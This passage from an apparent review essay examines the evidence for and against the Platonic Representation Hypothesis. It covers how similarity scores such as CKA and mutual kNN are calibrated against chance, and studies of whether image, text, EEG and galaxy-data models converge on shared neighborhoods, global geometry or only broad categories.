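- The table covers billions of items, while a representation has a few thousand numbers at most. The two could match only if the table had a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.
- Contrastive systems such as CLIP also adjust a scaling factor during training, which changes the optimum.
- It isn't clear what PMI has to do with models that don't learn contrastively.

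The last of these seems the most damaging, since all the language models in the 2024 image-text comparison learned by predicting the next token.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models agree on which attributes an object has. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an object's representation is approximately the sum of a small number of attribute vectors. Suppose a gull has the attributes white, bird and sea, a boat has white, vehicle and sea, and a pigeon has gray, bird and city. If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two objects' representations roughly counts the attributes they share. The gull and boat share two, the gull and pigeon share one, and the pigeon and boat share none. Each model can have its own vector for "white" and still produce the same counts. Architecture and training add bias to this signal, and limited data adds noise.

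They tested each part on 30 sets of representations from image, text and image-text models. For the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. Mutual kNN was usually higher between these sparse features than between the original vectors, especially across modalities. For the bias, they subtracted each model's average vector, and alignment rose for every pair of models. For the noise, they compared language models with text-embedding models on single English words. Alignment was higher for common words than for rare ones, and the drop followed the inverse square root of word frequency, as one would expect from sampling error.

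This account also explains why near neighbors match while the wider layout may not. Only pairs that share many attributes stand out above the bias and noise. But it doesn't solve the one-to-one problem, because a photograph and its caption have to share their attributes for the signal to match. Bangachev and colleagues allowed 128 active features for image models and only 32 for text models, reasoning that a picture contains more information than a one-sentence caption. The models they tested have at most 4 billion parameters.

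### Proofs in simplified networks

Two groups have proved that separately trained networks converge, under conditions that show how much the result demands.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyze deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, because multiplying one layer's matrix by an extra factor and the next layer's by the inverse of that factor changes the representation between them but not the output. So almost all the solutions that fit the data perfectly have different representations. Networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many steps on small random batches of data and acts roughly like an added penalty on large gradients (the quantities that set the size of each step). Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solutions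 with the smallest gradients all have the same representation, up to rotation and scale, in every layer. This holds even for two networks of different width and depth whose inputs are different linear views of the same data.

Bangachev and colleagues stress that none of the three pressures proposed by Huh and colleagues causes this perfect agreement. All the solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler or more capable than another, and the number of tasks plays no part. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as one source of simplicity bias, destroys the agreement in this model, as does transforming the training targets of one network or giving each network input features that the other lacks. An image model and a language model differ in both targets and inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover the hypothesis's best-known case. Bangachev and colleagues add that if every layer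 has the same representation, depth contributes nothing, which is unlike any practical network.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks closer to the ones people use. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give matching vectors to two views of the same thing, while a second term in its objective stops it from giving everything the same vector. They prove that JEPAs for different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation under three conditions: distinct states of the world must produce distinct observations, the training objective must have only one optimum up to rotation, and training must pair the same states of the world in every modality.

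On their account, most real training falls short of the third condition. Two captions of one scene share only the scene. Two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint, and the beginning and continuation of one document share its style, so a network can use part of its representation for features that have no counterpart in the other modality. Balestriero and LeCun count next-token prediction among the methods that fall short, which would explain why language models align with vision only partly and mainly through scale.

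To test this, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on pairs of texts that belong to the same web image. It reached a mutual kNN of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters. On the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach a given alignment. These results are evidence against capacity as the main cause. The text encoder never processed images, but unlike an ordinary language model, it was trained with information from them, because two texts counted as a pair only if they belonged to the same image.

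### Reality, or what people record

Even if models do converge on some table of co-occurrences, several critics think Huh and colleagues go too far in calling it a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to one. The PMI argument partly answers this objection, since representations can share a kernel, though Huh and colleagues present the PMI kernel as only one candidate for the end point.

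*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same state for gulls and for pigeons in bad light, does that state represent gulls, or anything that is either a gull or a pigeon in bad light? The evidence for convergence consists of correlations, which can't settle this question.

*Reality and Practice* objects only to the Platonic framing. It accepts the empirical convergence and the kernel mathematics, but points out that these concern only relations between items and how often things occur together in the data. Its alternative draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category resemble one another in overlapping ways without any single feature common to all. On this reading, pictures and words line up because people produce and use both under the same physical constraints. The shared geometry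 then reflects human practice at a given time, and would change as the practice changes.

The two positions are more similar than they appear. Huh and colleagues mention in a footnote that some scholars read Plato's allegory as rejecting any true state of the world, and they suggest that the joint distribution of observations could itself be the Platonic reality. The remaining disagreement is whether that distribution would have been much the same if people had photographed and written about other things.

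Models may also become similar because they learned from the same data. GPT, Llama, PaLM and other language models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, as Li and colleagues note. When they trained pairs of small networks on datasets that overlapped by controlled amounts, the representations became more similar as the overlap grew, and overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect. An image model and a language model have no training examples in common, but the photographs and sentences they learn from often come from the same web, where the same people chose the subjects. Developers' shared habits, which Huh and colleagues concede may matter, would add to the effect. Li and colleagues did not compare image models with language models, so how much shared data contributes to convergence across modalities is unknown.

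### Comparing models with galaxies

Astronomy allows a check that depends less on what people choose to write down, because astronomers have independent estimates of physical quantities. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) ran eleven families of models on 45,000 galaxies observed by both the ground-based Subaru telescope and the James Webb Space Telescope. Only one of the families had trained substantially on galaxy images. They left the models unchanged and fitted a linear predictor on top to predict a galaxy's redshift (how much its light has stretched on the way, which indicates distance), the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

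Larger models predicted these quantities better. Models that predicted them better also gave the same galaxies more similar neighbors across images from two telescopes, as measured by chance-corrected mutual kNN. The same was true across images and spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength instead of forming a picture. CKA showed no consistent relation. The mutual kNN results are probably the best evidence that agreement between models is related to the objects themselves.

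In two families, alignment tended not to increase with model size. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, it increased in only 9 of 27 comparisons, against 51 of 69 for the other families together. Borrell and colleagues then left DINOv3 out of the remaining alignment tests. They suggest that the smaller DINOv3 models converge on the large model used to train them rather than on other families. For PaliGemma, a vision-language model, alignment across instruments also tended to fall as the model grew. Only its language part grows between versions, while its vision encoder stays the same size, so the effect of scaling seems to depend on which part developers enlarge.

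In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, a more demanding follow-up by an overlapping team, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models and found significant neighborhood agreement in all 139 comparisons between surveys. Once they accounted for width and architecture, larger models weren't more aligned, which is further evidence against the capacity hypothesis.

They then fitted a predictor of redshift on one survey's images and applied it to another survey's images of the same galaxies. Within a single survey, the predictors had an average $R^2$ of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Across surveys, every $R^2$ was negative, with a median of −1.43. They deliberately allowed no adjustment between surveys, and a small correction for each telescope's colors and sharpness might recover some of the lost accuracy. Without such a correction,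 two galaxies that look alike through one telescope can also look alike through the other, yet predicting redshift can require a different formula for each telescope.

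## The case that only neighborhoods converge

In the galaxy comparisons, better models agreed more on which galaxies are neighbors, while CKA showed no consistent pattern. Gröger and colleagues find a similar difference between the two kinds of measure when they compare image and language models. They propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge on which inputs are neighbors, and they find little evidence that the overall layouts converge too. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, whose *Categories* deals with relations between things.

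Their argument begins with a flaw in the scores. Maria Brbić, who leads the group's laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, explains in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that two independent models with no training and no data have nothing in common, yet the scores still show some similarity between them.

### Wide models and chance agreement

Suppose two models independently give each of 1,024 items a vector of random numbers. A good similarity score should be near zero, but CKA is not, because its numerator is a sum of squared covariances between the two models' neurons. Each covariance is zero on average, but in a finite sample it is usually slightly positive or negative, and its square is positive either way. Wide models have millions of such pairs of neurons, so the small squares add up.

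Write $C$ for the table of these covariances and $d_x$ and $d_y$ for the two widths. If every neuron has variance 1 and no two neurons are correlated, Gröger and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

For widths of 768 and 4,096 and 1,024 items, the expected sum is about 3,075, though the two models are unrelated.

CKA divides this by the size of each model's own covariance table. Gröger and colleagues give only the rate at which the chance score grows, roughly width divided by sample size, so the estimate that follows is separate arithmetic and not theirs. A model's own table has $d$ diagonal entries close to 1 and about $d^2$ other entries whose squares average $1/n$. Its squared entries therefore add up to about $d + d^2/n = d(n+d)/n$, and

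$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d_x d_y / n}{\sqrt{\dfrac{d_x(n+d_x)}{n}\cdot\dfrac{d_y(n+d_y)}{n}}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_x d_y}{(n+d_x)(n+d_y)}}$$

For the same widths this is $\sqrt{768 \cdot 4096/(1792 \cdot 5120)}$, or about 0.59. With a language model of width 1,024 instead of 4,096, it is 0.46. So language models that produced only noise would seem to converge with the vision model as they grew wider.

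Real representations are less extreme, because their neurons are correlated and most of the variation lies along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all shufflings of the $n$ pairs, $\sqrt{r_x r_y}/(n-1)$. A layer's effective dimension $r$ is the squared sum of its variances along all directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. A layer that varies equally along 30 directions and not at all along the others has $r = 30$, however many neurons it has. If the two models had effective dimensions of 30 and 60, the chance score would be 0.04.

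The problem still shows up in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths from the same family, using the same 1,024 images. The score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues consider two models whose vectors each combine a shared signal with noise specific to that model. If the signal makes up half of each vector, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of items, the measured CKA climbs toward 1 as the models get wider.

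Mutual kNN doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of items.

### The best of many layers

Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers, which inflates the result in a second way. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8. Suppose that $M$ pairs of layers have chance scores with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. Gröger and colleagues prove that, provided large deviations are rare enough,

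$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Two models with 24 and 32 layers have $M = 768$ layer pairs, so $\sqrt{\log M}$ is 2.58. Doubling both depths quadruples the number of pairs to 3,072 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only to 2.83, which increases the allowance by about a tenth. The formula gives an upper bound, since neighboring layers resemble each other and 768 pairs therefore amount to fewer than 768 independent tries.

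The spread of the chance scores matters more than the number of tries. For mutual kNN with the usual settings, the chance score varies by about 0.001 if the items behave independently. The best of 768 tries would then be about 0.013, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues observed. For CKA, the chance score differs from layer to layer, and searching over layers compounds this problem because the search can pick a layer where the chance score happens to be high.

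Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial models made of pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers. The highest CKA across pairs of layers rose with the number of layers. It still rose when they corrected each pair's score before taking the highest, so they concluded that the correction has to apply to the highest score itself.

### Finding zero by shuffling

Their remedy works for any score with a known maximum. To compare a vision model with a language model:

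1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption, and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that picture 7 might go with caption 512. Apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Put $T$ and all the shuffled results in one list and find the 95th percentile, $\tau$.
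5. Rescale so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Shuffling breaks only the match between pictures and captions, leaving each model's width, depth and internal geometry unchanged. If that match didn't matter, the real pairing would be equivalent to a random shuffle, and its score would exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores at most 5 percent of the time.

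For example, with 199 shuffles the list has 200 entries, and $\tau$ is the 190th smallest. The table below uses invented numbers to compare one vision model with a small language model and a large one.

| | Small language model | Large language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA, real pairs | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| CKA, 95th percentile ($\tau$) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| **CKA, calibrated** | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Mutual kNN, real pairs | 0.100 | 0.130 |
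| Mutual kNN, 95th percentile ($\tau$) | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| **Mutual kNN, calibrated** | 0.088 | 0.119 |

The large model's raw CKA is a third higher than the small model's, but its chance level has risen even more, so its calibrated score is slightly lower. Calibration barely changes mutual kNN, which is still higher for the large model.

### The 2024 test, recalibrated

Gröger and colleagues then re-ran the image-text test of Huh and colleagues with 17 vision models and 12 language models (204 pairs). They computed each score's correlation with how well the language models predict text, before and after calibration.

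| Score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Unbiased CKA removes most of the width problem by leaving out each item's similarity to itself. The Procrustes score rotates one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It is slow to calibrate, so Gröger and colleagues computed it only for the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2. On those pairs, linear CKA falls from 0.92 to 0.31.

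The split between global and neighborhood scores is clear, and it held for all five families of vision models and for stricter and looser percentiles. The split matters most for work that relied on global scores. The main result of Huh and colleagues still holds because it is based on mutual kNN, a neighborhood score.

### Is a correlation of 0.45 a vanished trend?

Gröger and colleagues write in their results that the CKA trend disappears, but in their abstract that it "largely disappears". The abstract's wording fits their numbers better, because differences in language skill still account for about 20 percent of the variation in linear CKA after calibration, down from about 74 percent before.

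A correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models. With only 12 independent points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, so 0.45 is compatible with either no trend or a moderate one. RSA would have been a useful check, since it compares the whole layout and its chance level stays near zero at any width, but Gröger and colleagues do not report a trend for it.

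Calibrated CKA also isn't zero, and all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the global and local scores. Vision and language models do share some of their overall layout, but calibrated CKA doesn't clearly increase with skill.

The unbiased CKA figure is the most striking in the table and the hardest to explain. Shi and colleagues prove that, under shuffling, unbiased CKA averages zero and typically deviates from it by $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is about 0.0014 for 1,024 items. Correcting for such a small chance level should barely affect a trend unless the raw scores are also tiny. In their experiments, calibration moved the trends in unbiased CKA by at most 0.06. Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family of language models, whereas Gröger and colleagues pooled the families, but this difference alone doesn't explain why calibration would remove a trend in only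 one of the studies.

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating the best score over many layers can itself erase a trend. Suppose layer A scores 0.35 on real pairs and 0.10 on shuffled ones, while layer B scores 0.30 on both. The best real score comes from A and the best shuffled score from B, so the calibrated result is about 0.07, although calibrating A alone would give 0.28. If the chance level of layers like B rises with model size, the trend can disappear even though A's agreement keeps growing.

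To test this, they computed the rank correlation between CKA and language model size within four families, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Best layer pair, raw | Best layer pair, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

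That seems right, though their evidence is also thin. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for any correlation to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the best one also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction.

They also found that removing the cap that Huh and colleagues put on unusually large entries reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN. This is a problem for both sides, because the trend in neighborhoods can also depend on a processing step that has little to do with what the models have learned.

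### Neighbors without distances

Gröger and colleagues claim, in their Aristotelian hypothesis, that models agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far away those neighbors are.

The evidence comes from a version of CKA that turns distances into similarities using $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\sigma^2)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, so a small value makes the score depend on exact distances between close items. At $\sigma = 0.1$, raw scores were near 1 for all models, but calibrated scores were about 0 and, for most pairs of models, indistinguishable from chance.

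This test may be too strict to reveal much. If all vectors have length one, as in the original protocol, two items with a cosine similarity of 0.95 get a similarity of only 0.007 at this bandwidth. Nearly every off-diagonal entry in both tables is therefore close to zero, so any two models look the same, shuffled or not. At $\sigma = 0.5$, agreement exceeded chance and rose with model size before leveling off.

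*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. It also used 204 vision-language pairs and the same calibration, but kept the neighbor lists fixed and weighted each shared neighbor from 0 to 1 by how well the two models agreed on its distance. At the loosest setting, where a 10 percent mismatch in distance reduces a neighbor's weight to 0.91, the score kept 86 percent of its original value. At the next setting, where the same mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39, the score kept 39 percent. At stricter settings, the score fell almost to zero and its rise with model size flattened.

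These numbers support the claim that models agree less on distances than on neighbors. They also suggest that typical mismatches are around 10 to 20 percent. That isn't a large disagreement, although distances between points in high-dimensional spaces often differ little to begin with.

You and colleagues dispute the hypothesis's other claim, that agreement is only local. CKA covers the whole dataset but also depends on the sizes of similarities. To separate these two properties, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins all $n$ items at the smallest total length. Two models' trees can share links even if the lengths of those links differ. The overlap exceeded chance in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, so they conclude that relations between items also converge globally, while distances converge much less, both locally and globally.

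Shi and colleagues object that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In a sample of 2,047 items, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two models shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in at least 93 percent of model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. The spanning tree therefore adds little evidence of global convergence beyond what nearest neighbors provide.

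Shi and colleagues prove that two models trained with different objectives can agree on neighbors but not on distances, even with enough data to learn the same relations between items. In a simplified world with a finite number of items, one contrastive objective leads to squared distances $D$ and another to $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a constant. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first model become 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. The formula preserves the order of distances, so all neighbor lists match, but the larger squared distance is no longer twice the smaller one.

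Pretrained models don't seem to differ in this simple way. When Shi and colleagues fitted the best order-preserving curve between the squared distances of a vision model and those of a language model, it typically explained only about 0.1 percent more of the disagreement than a straight line did. Most of the disagreement thus involves the order of distances as well as their size, and neighbor lists match only in part. (Koepke and colleagues also object that ten neighbors among 1,024 items is itself a coarse measure, which the section on broad categories takes up.)

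### Video and brain recordings

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned videos. They used four sizes of VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of videos, each trained further on Kinetics, a collection of clips labeled by action. Calibrated CKA again did not rise with language model size. Mutual kNN did, but only for the two largest video models, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak for a better language model to make a difference.

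Larger size and further training on Kinetics both raised the video models' neighborhood agreement with text. The effect of the Kinetics training is hard to interpret, because the action labels bring in some language. You et al. found significant neighborhood agreement in all 143 of their video-text pairs.

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models of EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, with one another and with vision and language models. The EEG models processed recordings of six people watching the same television series, the vision models processed the scenes, and the language models processed descriptions of the scenes.

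This kind of data exposes a weakness in plain shuffling. Consecutive moments of a recording resemble each other, and so do consecutive moments of a television scene. Two models can therefore agree that neighboring moments are similar without agreeing about anything else. Shuffling the moments destroys this smoothness and sets the chance level too low. Waehner and colleagues instead slid one recording along the other, which keeps the smoothness and breaks only the match. In one comparison, raw mutual kNN rose with the size of the EEG model, but so did the chance level, and the calibrated score did not consistently increase. (Gröger and colleagues also caution that plain shuffling assumes interchangeable items and recommend restricted shuffles otherwise.)

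Among the EEG models, those better at predicting standard features of the signal were more similar to other families on both mutual kNN and CKA. Better EEG models also agreed more with language models on CKA but showed no consistent gain on mutual kNN, the reverse of the Aristotelian pattern. Waehner and colleagues suggest that an EEG model's nearest neighbors may depend on low-level sensory detail, while weaker similarities in meaning are spread over the whole dataset. They did not test this explanation, and the study covers only one dataset. If the pattern holds on other datasets, whether local or global structure converges may depend on the kind of data.

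### Refinement or refutation

Gröger and colleagues present their Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models with exactly the same geometry also have the same neighbors, but models with the same neighbors can differ in geometry. The Platonic hypothesis therefore implies the Aristotelian one and claims more. They regard the calibrated results as support for the weaker claim and report little evidence for the stronger one in the setting they tested, though they don't rule it out.

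Global agreement guarantees agreement on neighbors only when it is perfect. Two models can agree fairly well on the overall layout and still disagree about which items are closest, as the EEG results illustrate. A study of models that agree only partly therefore has to measure both kinds of agreement.

EPFL's article states the disagreement more sharply than the paper does, saying that AI systems do not converge toward a single universal representation in the way many researchers had begun to imagine. It also reports that, before publishing, the group contacted the MIT researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. Brbić calls their response "very constructive", but the article does not quote them.

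## The case that only broad categories are shared

Gröger and colleagues conclude that image models and language models agree on which items are neighbors. In a paper first published in April 2026 and later revised, Koepke and colleagues argue that this agreement extends only to broad categories. On their account, both kinds of model place cars near other vehicles and far from birds, but they disagree about which cars are most alike.

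Koepke and colleagues borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as one kind of animal perceives it. A dog and its owner, for example, have different Umwelten in the same park. They think that vision and language models also have separate Umwelten, which overlap in coarse structure and differ in fine structure. If so, an alignment score measures how well one model's representation translates into the other's, and a rising score doesn't mean that the two representations are becoming the same.

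### A car in a small gallery

Suppose one of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures in the 2024 test shows a red hatchback on a street, with the caption "Fiat Panda in Turin". In a set this small, only a few other pictures show cars. The image model ranks those pictures first because they look more like the hatchback than a church or an insect does. The language model ranks their captions first because a Fiat is a car. Buses and trucks probably fill some of the remaining places in both lists. The two models share several neighbors even though they have hardly had to compare one car with another.

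If we add a million captioned pictures, thousands of which show cars, the image model can fill all ten places in its list with red hatchbacks photographed from the same angle, and the language model can fill its ten with captions about other Fiats or other streets in Turin. Both lists are better than before, but they may have no items in common.

The nearest neighbors in the small gallery are not very close. In OpenLLaMA, the cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbor is about 0.50 with 1,024 items and about 0.76 with a million. For images in DINOv2, it rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

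### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept a fixed set of about 1,000 query items and enlarged the gallery from which neighbors were drawn. After removing duplicates, they used up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and up to 15 million from LAION, a collection of web pictures with accompanying text. Between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mutual kNN at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. At $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which means the models agreed on the nearest neighbor of about one query in a thousand. Most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

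The low scores are still far above chance. Ten random picks from 15 million items would give a score of about 0.0000007, so 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times chance in the small gallery. The two models therefore share enough to rule out nearly all of the 15 million items, but not enough to settle on the same ten. (Leftover near-duplicates account for part of the 12,000.)

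Agreement between models of the same modality changed much less as the gallery grew. At $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These pairs were likely to agree, since the models in each come from one family and had similar training. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which were trained differently, agreed less, but their scores were also much more stable than those of the image-text pairs.

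Koepke and colleagues checked several other explanations for the fall:

- Choosing the best pair of layers again at each gallery size made no difference, and neither did correcting for chance.
- The fall also appeared with larger versions of both models, with Gemma and Mistral as the language model, and with CLIP as the image model, although CLIP had learned from captions.
- Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote new captions of about 480 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. Scores were higher throughout but still fell as the gallery grew.
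- Text paired with video and text paired with sound behaved in the same way on galleries of up to 100,000 items.

When $k$ was kept at one percent of the gallery, the score between images and text stayed about the same as the gallery grew. In a gallery of a million items, this means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbors. Two such lists for the Fiat could overlap considerably because both contain many vehicles, even if the nearest cars differ.

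### Is ten out of a thousand local?

Gröger and colleagues call mutual kNN with $k=10$ a local measure, unlike CKA, which is global. They also consider it an advantage that researchers can fix $k$ across experiments, whereas a model's width is set by its design. Koepke and colleagues reply that the size of a neighborhood depends on $k$ divided by the size of the gallery. With $k=10$ and a gallery of 1,024, the neighborhood is about the nearest one percent, which they consider coarse.

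Koepke and colleagues are right on this point. If the 1,024 items are a random sample of a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbors in the sample are roughly a random sample of its nearest one percent in the collection. The small test therefore estimates how far two models agree about the nearest one percent. A larger gallery with $k$ at one percent estimates the same thing more precisely, which is why the score stays stable. Herbst and colleagues also find it roughly constant for one neighbor in 102 items, five in 512 and ten in 1,024, though they tested no larger galleries.

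The same result can fairly be called "local" compared with CKA and "coarse" compared with a search through millions of items. Gröger and colleagues ran their image-text test on 1,024 pairs, so their evidence supports shared neighborhoods at the scale of one percent. It doesn't show that models agree on "who is near whom" among items that are all close together. Koepke and colleagues report that the trend toward better alignment in stronger language models disappears at $k=10$ in the million-item gallery and returns when $k$ is one percent of the gallery.

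It is less clear that the falling score shows a break between coarse and fine structure, because the score would also fall if two models agreed equally well, but imperfectly, at every scale. Suppose that, for a given query, the two models' similarities to the gallery items follow bell curves with a fixed correlation $\rho$. Agreement on the top fraction $p$ of items is then the probability that an item in one model's top fraction is also in the other's. For any $\rho$ below 1, this probability shrinks toward zero as $p$ does. The closest of 15 million items in one model has an extreme similarity to the query there, but usually only a fairly high one in the other model.

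A correlation of 0.51 reproduces the first score in the table below. The last column shows what the same correlation predicts for the other scores. This calculation is a rough check and does not come from Koepke and colleagues.

| Gallery | $k$ | Measured score | Predicted with $\rho = 0.51$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
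| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A single parameter, the correlation $\rho$, accounts for most of the fall in the score. It also explains why same-modality pairs are more stable, because the score falls much more slowly when the correlation is high. With $\rho = 0.9$, the predicted score at $k=1$ falls from about 0.44 on 1,024 items to 0.26 on a million, which is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' report that same-modality scores at most halved.

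On the million Wikipedia pairs, the calculation gives roughly a tenfold fall at $k=1$ between images and text, but the reported fall is about fiftyfold. The nearest neighbors may therefore agree less than a single correlation implies, although a score this low depends on one or two matches among about a thousand queries. The scaling test shows that image and language models agree only moderately, and that this isn't enough for them to pick out the same neighbors in a large collection. Showing that they agree on categories but disagree within them would require comparing the models within individual categories.

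### Several captions for one picture

All of these tests assume one-to-one pairs of pictures and captions, which real data often lack. In the English Wikipedia data, 7.1 percent of captions go with more than one picture, and the caption "coat of arms" appears 2,716 times after duplicate pictures are removed.

To test the assumption, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to twelve generated images for each text prompt and up to eleven generated captions for each real picture. They started with one-to-one pairs, then added either the extra images or the extra captions. Mutual kNN at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 with the extra images and from 0.110 to 0.008 with the extra captions. It also fell on natural Wikipedia data with up to five captions per picture or five pictures per caption.

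This could happen even if two models agreed perfectly. Suppose each prompt has five images. The nearest neighbors of one image of a red car are probably the four others made from the same prompt, so they take four of the ten places in its neighbor list. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, which the test excludes because it is the query, so the text list contains ten other prompts. At most six of the ten places can then match. With twelve images per prompt, the other eleven can fill all ten places, and the score can fall to zero.

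CKA and RSA don't have this problem. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59 as Koepke and colleagues added images. Mutual kNN also remained stable when it used a fixed radius around each query instead of ten neighbors and counted all images of one prompt as the same item.

Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute this fall to the measure. Their abstract lists the fall with the other evidence against convergence, but their discussion calls it a limitation of the protocol. The second description fits better, because this experiment shows that fixed-$k$ mutual kNN is a poor tool for many-to-many data and provides no separate evidence that the models disagree. They don't extend this explanation to the fall in larger galleries, where same-modality pairs faced the same crowding and kept most of their agreement.

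### Two pictures for one prompt

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) also studied many-to-many data but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that vision and language models share more than coarse alignment and "capture fine semantic gradients that track human judgments".

Their main evidence comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people wrote a prompt, looked at two images generated from it and chose the one they preferred. He and colleagues took 1,000 of these choices and made two sets with the same prompts, one with the preferred images and one with the rejected ones. For eight pairs of vision and language models, they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's on four-fifths of the items and measured how well it predicted the remaining fifth. The preferred images aligned better with the prompts than the rejected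 ones did in every pair. The result also held with CKA and with newer language models such as Qwen and Phi-3.

A reverse version of the test used several captions for one picture. It is weaker because there were no human ratings of the captions, so it used CLIP's score for how well each caption fit. CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, so the test compares one measure of image-text fit with another.

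The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose a prompt asks for a red car beside a lighthouse, and one of the two images has no lighthouse. People will tend to prefer the complete image, and its vector will also be easier to predict from the prompt. This only requires both models to represent whether a lighthouse is present, whereas mutual kNN in a dense gallery tests whether they agree on which of a hundred pictures of red cars beside lighthouses are most alike. He and colleagues also base their significance tests on consistency across eight pairs of models, all tested on the same 1,000 prompts, so the tests are weak evidence that other prompts would give the same result.

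Their experiments with edited pictures help show how much detail the models share. Turning photographs gray or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably lower alignment in their main set of models. Keeping only the objects lowered it, and keeping only the background lowered it further. So agreement depends on both the objects in a scene and their surroundings. That is more detail than a broad category such as "vehicle", but it leaves out much of what distinguishes two photographs of the same kind of car.

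### Inside the categories of ImageNet

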